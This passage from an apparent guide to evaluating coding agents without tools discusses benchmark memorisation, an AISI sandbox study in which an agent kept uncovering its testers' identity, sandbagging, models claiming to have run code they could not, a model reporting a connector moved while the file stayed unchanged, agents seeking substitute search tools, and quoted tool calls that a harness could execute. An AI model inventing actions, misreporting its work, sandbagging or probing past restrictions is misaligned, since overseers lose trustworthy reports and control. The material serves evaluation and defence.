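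The tool ban was stricter in Claude Code than in Codex CLI. For two Claude models, the researchers started Claude Code with `--tools ""`, a deny rule for MCP tools, `--strict-mcp-config` and `--restricted`, much like the command described earlier. Their list of key switches doesn't include `--bare` or a replacement system prompt, so Claude Code may have added some text of its own. For four GPT models, they used Codex CLI with a read-only sandbox and a prompt telling the model not to use tools. None of the listed Codex switches removes the shell, so the models could still have used it. This probably made little difference, because the working folder held only material already in the prompt.

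The study also shows why researchers should record the settings that took effect. The configuration for the later coding runs allowed Codex to write only in the project folder, but the processes the researchers inspected had full access to the machine.

No model produced a fully correct set of updated requirements for any of the 312 requests that contained enough information. One wrong field made the whole answer count as wrong. With partial credit, the models averaged between 0.05 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found 67% to 92% of the evidence they needed, but only 23% to 43% of the messages they cited were relevant.

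Models made some errors even when they had the information they needed. In a circuit-board project, the client asked to move the battery connector to the back of the board. Claude Opus 5.5 listed the board's eight mounting holes among the existing requirements, then left out the entire mechanical layout when it wrote the updated requirements in the same response. Wang and colleagues ran this phase only without tools, so their results don't show whether a search tool would have helped the models keep track of a long history.

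Better planning would not have made most of the projects succeed either. On the 37 requests for which the researchers could test the finished work, agents working directly from the full history with coding tools completed 11 of 222 runs (4.95%). They completed 18 (8.1%) when the researchers gave them the correct updated requirements.

### Removing the web but keeping local tools

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "closed-book" more loosely. It tests whether a memory of earlier work helps coding agents, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in public software projects. The developers' fixes are online, so an agent with web access can find the answer instead of working it out.

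Chen and colleagues told the agent not to look for solutions and switched off its web search and fetch tools. A program also checked all calls to the agent's remaining tools and blocked requests for code-hosting sites, search engines and the project's version history. The agent kept its shell and its tools for reading, searching and editing files. It could also download software packages and use the network where a task required it.

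An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Claude Code harness solved 93.3% of 344 tasks with unrestricted web access and 73.2% under these rules, a difference of about 69 tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to published fixes, which the agent often retrieved when it had unrestricted access. The rules also banned documentation and tutorials, so some of the drop may come from blocking legitimate research that a human programmer would also do.

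The 20-point drop measures the effect of losing outside retrieval. It provides little evidence about the effect of removing every tool, because the agent could still read the code and run tests. An agent with no tools would have no code to work on unless someone pasted it into the prompt. Its score would then depend heavily on who chose the files, since finding the right file is often a large part of fixing a bug.

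The maintainer can measure the cost for her own work with the kind of paired runs described earlier, giving the model the same old bug reports and pasted files with and without tools. If *a* is the number of reports that the model handles correctly only with tools, *b* the number it handles correctly only without them, and *n* the total, then:

```
cost of removing tools = (a − b) / n
```

Suppose that out of 100 reports, the model succeeds on 25 only with tools and on 5 only without them. Removing the tools then lowers its success rate by 20 percentage points. An evaluator should also check the 25 individually, because the model may have used its tools to find the published fix for some of them. She may not want to count those cases as a loss, since they show what the model can look up.

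Models that plan before seeing the files can also ask for clarification they don't need. In one variant of their experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the models the correct earlier requirements and had them apply the client's request before they saw the project. According to the reference answers, all 37 requests contained enough information to proceed. The models still asked for clarification in 86 of 222 runs, and those runs never reached the coding stage. Overall, 10 runs succeeded, compared with 11 when the agents worked directly on the project. The inputs also differed, so the planning step alone may not explain the results.

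### Published answers in the training data

A model without tools still has two sources of knowledge, its training and its prompt. Blocking the web limits what can enter the prompt during the test, but it doesn't affect a fix the model has already learned.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark with a locked test procedure, lists among its limitations that the procedure prevents models from looking up the fixes for its tasks but not from remembering them. The tasks come from public projects, and the fixes are older than the models being tested.

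*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) measured how much models remember of SWE-bench Verified. Each model started with only a task's identifier and a few pieces of information from the bug report. It could not see the project's files, the tests or the fix. Human experts judged what the model recalled and decided whether to reveal more of the report. They sorted the evidence into four levels:

- no useful recall of the task
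- the names of affected files or parts of the code
- the central idea of the fix
- actual lines of the fix, or details of the tests

Every model showed clear evidence of leaked data on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. This recall is the stronger evidence of memory, because a model that knows a project well might guess the right file from a bug description but is much less likely to guess the exact lines a developer changed.

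Testing models on files outside the benchmark gives an idea of how much guessing contributes. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the correct file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for files outside the benchmark. The gap suggests that some of the success on SWE-bench came from memory of the benchmark. But both figures are maximums and may come from different models, so the difference between them isn't a reliable estimate of how much.

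OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because models remembered some of its tasks. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. The Decoder names GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview among them. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. Some tests check for details that the task description leaves out, which a model can supply if it remembers the original fix.

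Recall can also appear in much longer pieces of code. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents build whole programs from a specification, and the benchmark measures how much of the result matches the original public code. It divides each file into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens. If G is the collection of sequences in the agent's code and R the collection in the original, then:

```
containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|
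```

A file of 211 tokens has 200 such sequences. If 130 of them also occur in the original, containment is 65%. Containment exceeded 50% on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5 and on 25 for Claude Opus 5, with a maximum of about 98% for each. It never exceeded 50% for eight other models. Standard code that many programs share can raise containment somewhat, but is unlikely to explain a value of 98%.

Not every test shows copying. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared successful solutions with the original changes on two kinds of task, restructuring code and writing tests, and found that the solutions did not look like verbatim copies. The paper cautions that this doesn't rule out memorisation. A model could remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. Recall therefore has to be measured for each benchmark and model.

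### Clues in the prompt

Sometimes the prompt contains the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, which found that in 32.67% of successful SWE-bench fixes, the solution was in the bug report or its comments. A sealed agent could copy such a solution without remembering or working out anything. If the maintainer wants to test diagnosis, she should remove any comment that explains the cause.

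A question can also give away its answer less directly. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long documents, first put all 1,604 questions to three models without the documents, telling the models to abstain unless they were confident. It then removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. This procedure doesn't show whether the models remembered the answers or guessed them from the wording, but either is a problem for a test of reading.

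Names and identifiers can trigger memories too. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), agents play ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose public versions have known names. Rodionov replaced each name with a random one so that the agent could not use it to look up or recall the game, but notes that an agent might still recognise a game from what it sees. Likewise, the maintainer can remove the project's name and the issue number from a bug report, but the model may still recognise it from a distinctive error message.

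*Cross-Context Verification* proposes testing whether a model remembers a solution by asking the same question in several separate sessions. A remembered solution should be the same each time, while solutions the model works out should vary. The method needs only the model's answers, so it suits an agent without tools. But a simple bug may have only one sensible fix, in which case a model that reasons correctly will also repeat itself. Agreement between sessions is stronger evidence of memory if the answers share arbitrary details, such as an unusual variable name that also appears in the original solution.

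The most reliable test uses a bug that nobody had published when the model was trained. The maintainer could use a recent report about private code, after removing any comments on the cause. If the model diagnoses that bug correctly without tools, it can't have remembered the fix.

### What an agent with tools learned about its test environment

In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the OpenClaw agent in a sandbox with restricted network access and asked it to find out how and why its testers had deployed it. They tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found the same information another way.

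The agent got most of its findings by using tools:

| What the agent learned | Source | Could a sealed agent learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's name | Domain names in network settings and certificates | Only if the prompt reveals it |
| The operator's full name | A username in the network settings | Only if the prompt reveals it |
| The cloud provider and hardware | Hardware identifiers and version details | Only if the prompt reveals them |
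| How model requests were routed | Its own configuration files | Only if the prompt reveals it |
| A timeline of AISI's research | A list of over 1,000 model names, returned by one request | Only if the prompt includes the list |
| That it was in a test | The set-up, combined with what it knew about AISI | Possibly |

The last finding depended partly on what the agent had learned in training. It knew what AISI does, so once it found the name, it could infer why it was in a sandbox. An agent with no tools has the same background knowledge but can't search for the name. It may still get a clue if the harness adds the working folder's path to the prompt and that path includes the operator's username or employer.

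An unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test, as AISI points out, so removing every clue doesn't solve the problem. A prompt that contains only a bug report and a strict answer format may also look like a test. A model that suspects a test may behave differently from how it would in normal use. It might even perform badly on purpose to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. The maintainer can reduce the difference by using the same prompt for her test reports as for her real ones.

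AISI asked the agent to investigate, so the study shows what an agent can find out when it tries, but not how often an agent would investigate during an ordinary task.

### Claims about actions that never happened

In 2025, the research organisation Transluce found that OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code it had no way of running. Such a claim is easy to check when it comes from a sealed agent, because it must be false. If the agent's summary of a bug report includes "I reproduced the crash on version 2.3", the maintainer knows the model made this up, unless it is quoting the person who filed the report.

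When an agent has tools, somebody has to check its claims about what it did against a record of what happened. Two benchmarks build this check into their scoring. *Claw-Eval* (2026) has agents work with simulated services, such as an email system, that log every request they receive. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) also scores agents from the services' records, so an agent that describes sending an email but never sends it gets no credit.

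The agent's own files are not a sufficient record. In one of the runs where Wang and colleagues supplied the correct requirements, GPT-5.6 Sol had to move the same battery connector. It updated the design summary and a structured description of the board with the new position but left the circuit-board file byte-for-byte identical to the original. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the connector had been moved.

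A related problem arises when a model lacks information and can't look it up. In the planning phase of *Take It from Here*, the instructions stated that the models had no access to the project and should ask questions if something essential was missing. Something essential was missing for 37 requests. With the full history, the models correctly chose to ask in 51% to 78% of these cases. In the rest, they either went ahead or failed to give a valid answer. They also failed to go ahead on 18% to 53% of the 312 requests with enough information. Always going ahead would have been right for 89% of all requests, while the models were right for 50% to 79%.

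These figures concern missing information, so they don't measure how often current models invent tool use. But they show that models don't reliably respond correctly even when they are told what they lack and given a way to say so.

A model that loses one tool may look for a substitute among those it still has. Rodionov switched off web search in Codex, but a second search tool was still available through Codex's Apps feature. Agents running GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs (0.18%). He excluded every batch that contained such an attempt and later disabled Apps by setting `features.apps=false`. Sealing a Codex session requires this setting as well as those mentioned earlier.

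Operators should also remove instructions for tools they have taken away. *ClawEnvKit* gives some agents access to its services through a text file, added to the prompt, that explains how to call them from a shell. If an operator removed the shell but left the file, the prompt would describe actions the model could not take, and the model might write as if it had taken them.

To test for invented actions, the maintainer can give the sealed agent 20 bug reports and ask it to run the steps in each one and report the result. The agent should reply that it cannot run anything. Any result it reports is invented, so she can count the inventions without checking logs. She should use the system prompt from her real sessions, because a sentence telling the model that it has no tools may change the outcome.

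### Text that resembles a tool call

A model may also write text that looks like a tool call, with a tool's name and arguments in the usual format. In a sealed session, the harness must treat this as ordinary text. If the harness searches answers for such calls and runs them, the model has tools again, even if the settings deny them all.

A harness that acts on any text resembling a tool call can execute a call that the model was only quoting. Suppose the maintainer's project is itself a coding agent, and a user reports that it deleted the wrong folder. The report includes a log with the tool call that caused the damage, and a good summary might quote that call. The harness would then delete the folder on the maintainer's machine, even though the report was genuine and nobody had asked for a deletion. A hostile stranger could cause the same deletion on purpose by asking the model to quote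 a particular line.

Provider APIs avoid this confusion by returning tool calls separately from text, so a harness should ignore any call that appears only in the text.

A model on the maintainer's own computer needs more care. It produces a single stream of tokens, and the software that runs it typically uses special markers to recognise tool calls in that stream. She should turn off this recognition for a sealed session. The software should also treat any marker a stranger types into a bug report as ordinary characters.

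The harness can still search the answers for text that looks like a tool call, as long as it only records what it finds. This record would partly replace the log of rejected calls that the maintainer loses when she removes the tools.
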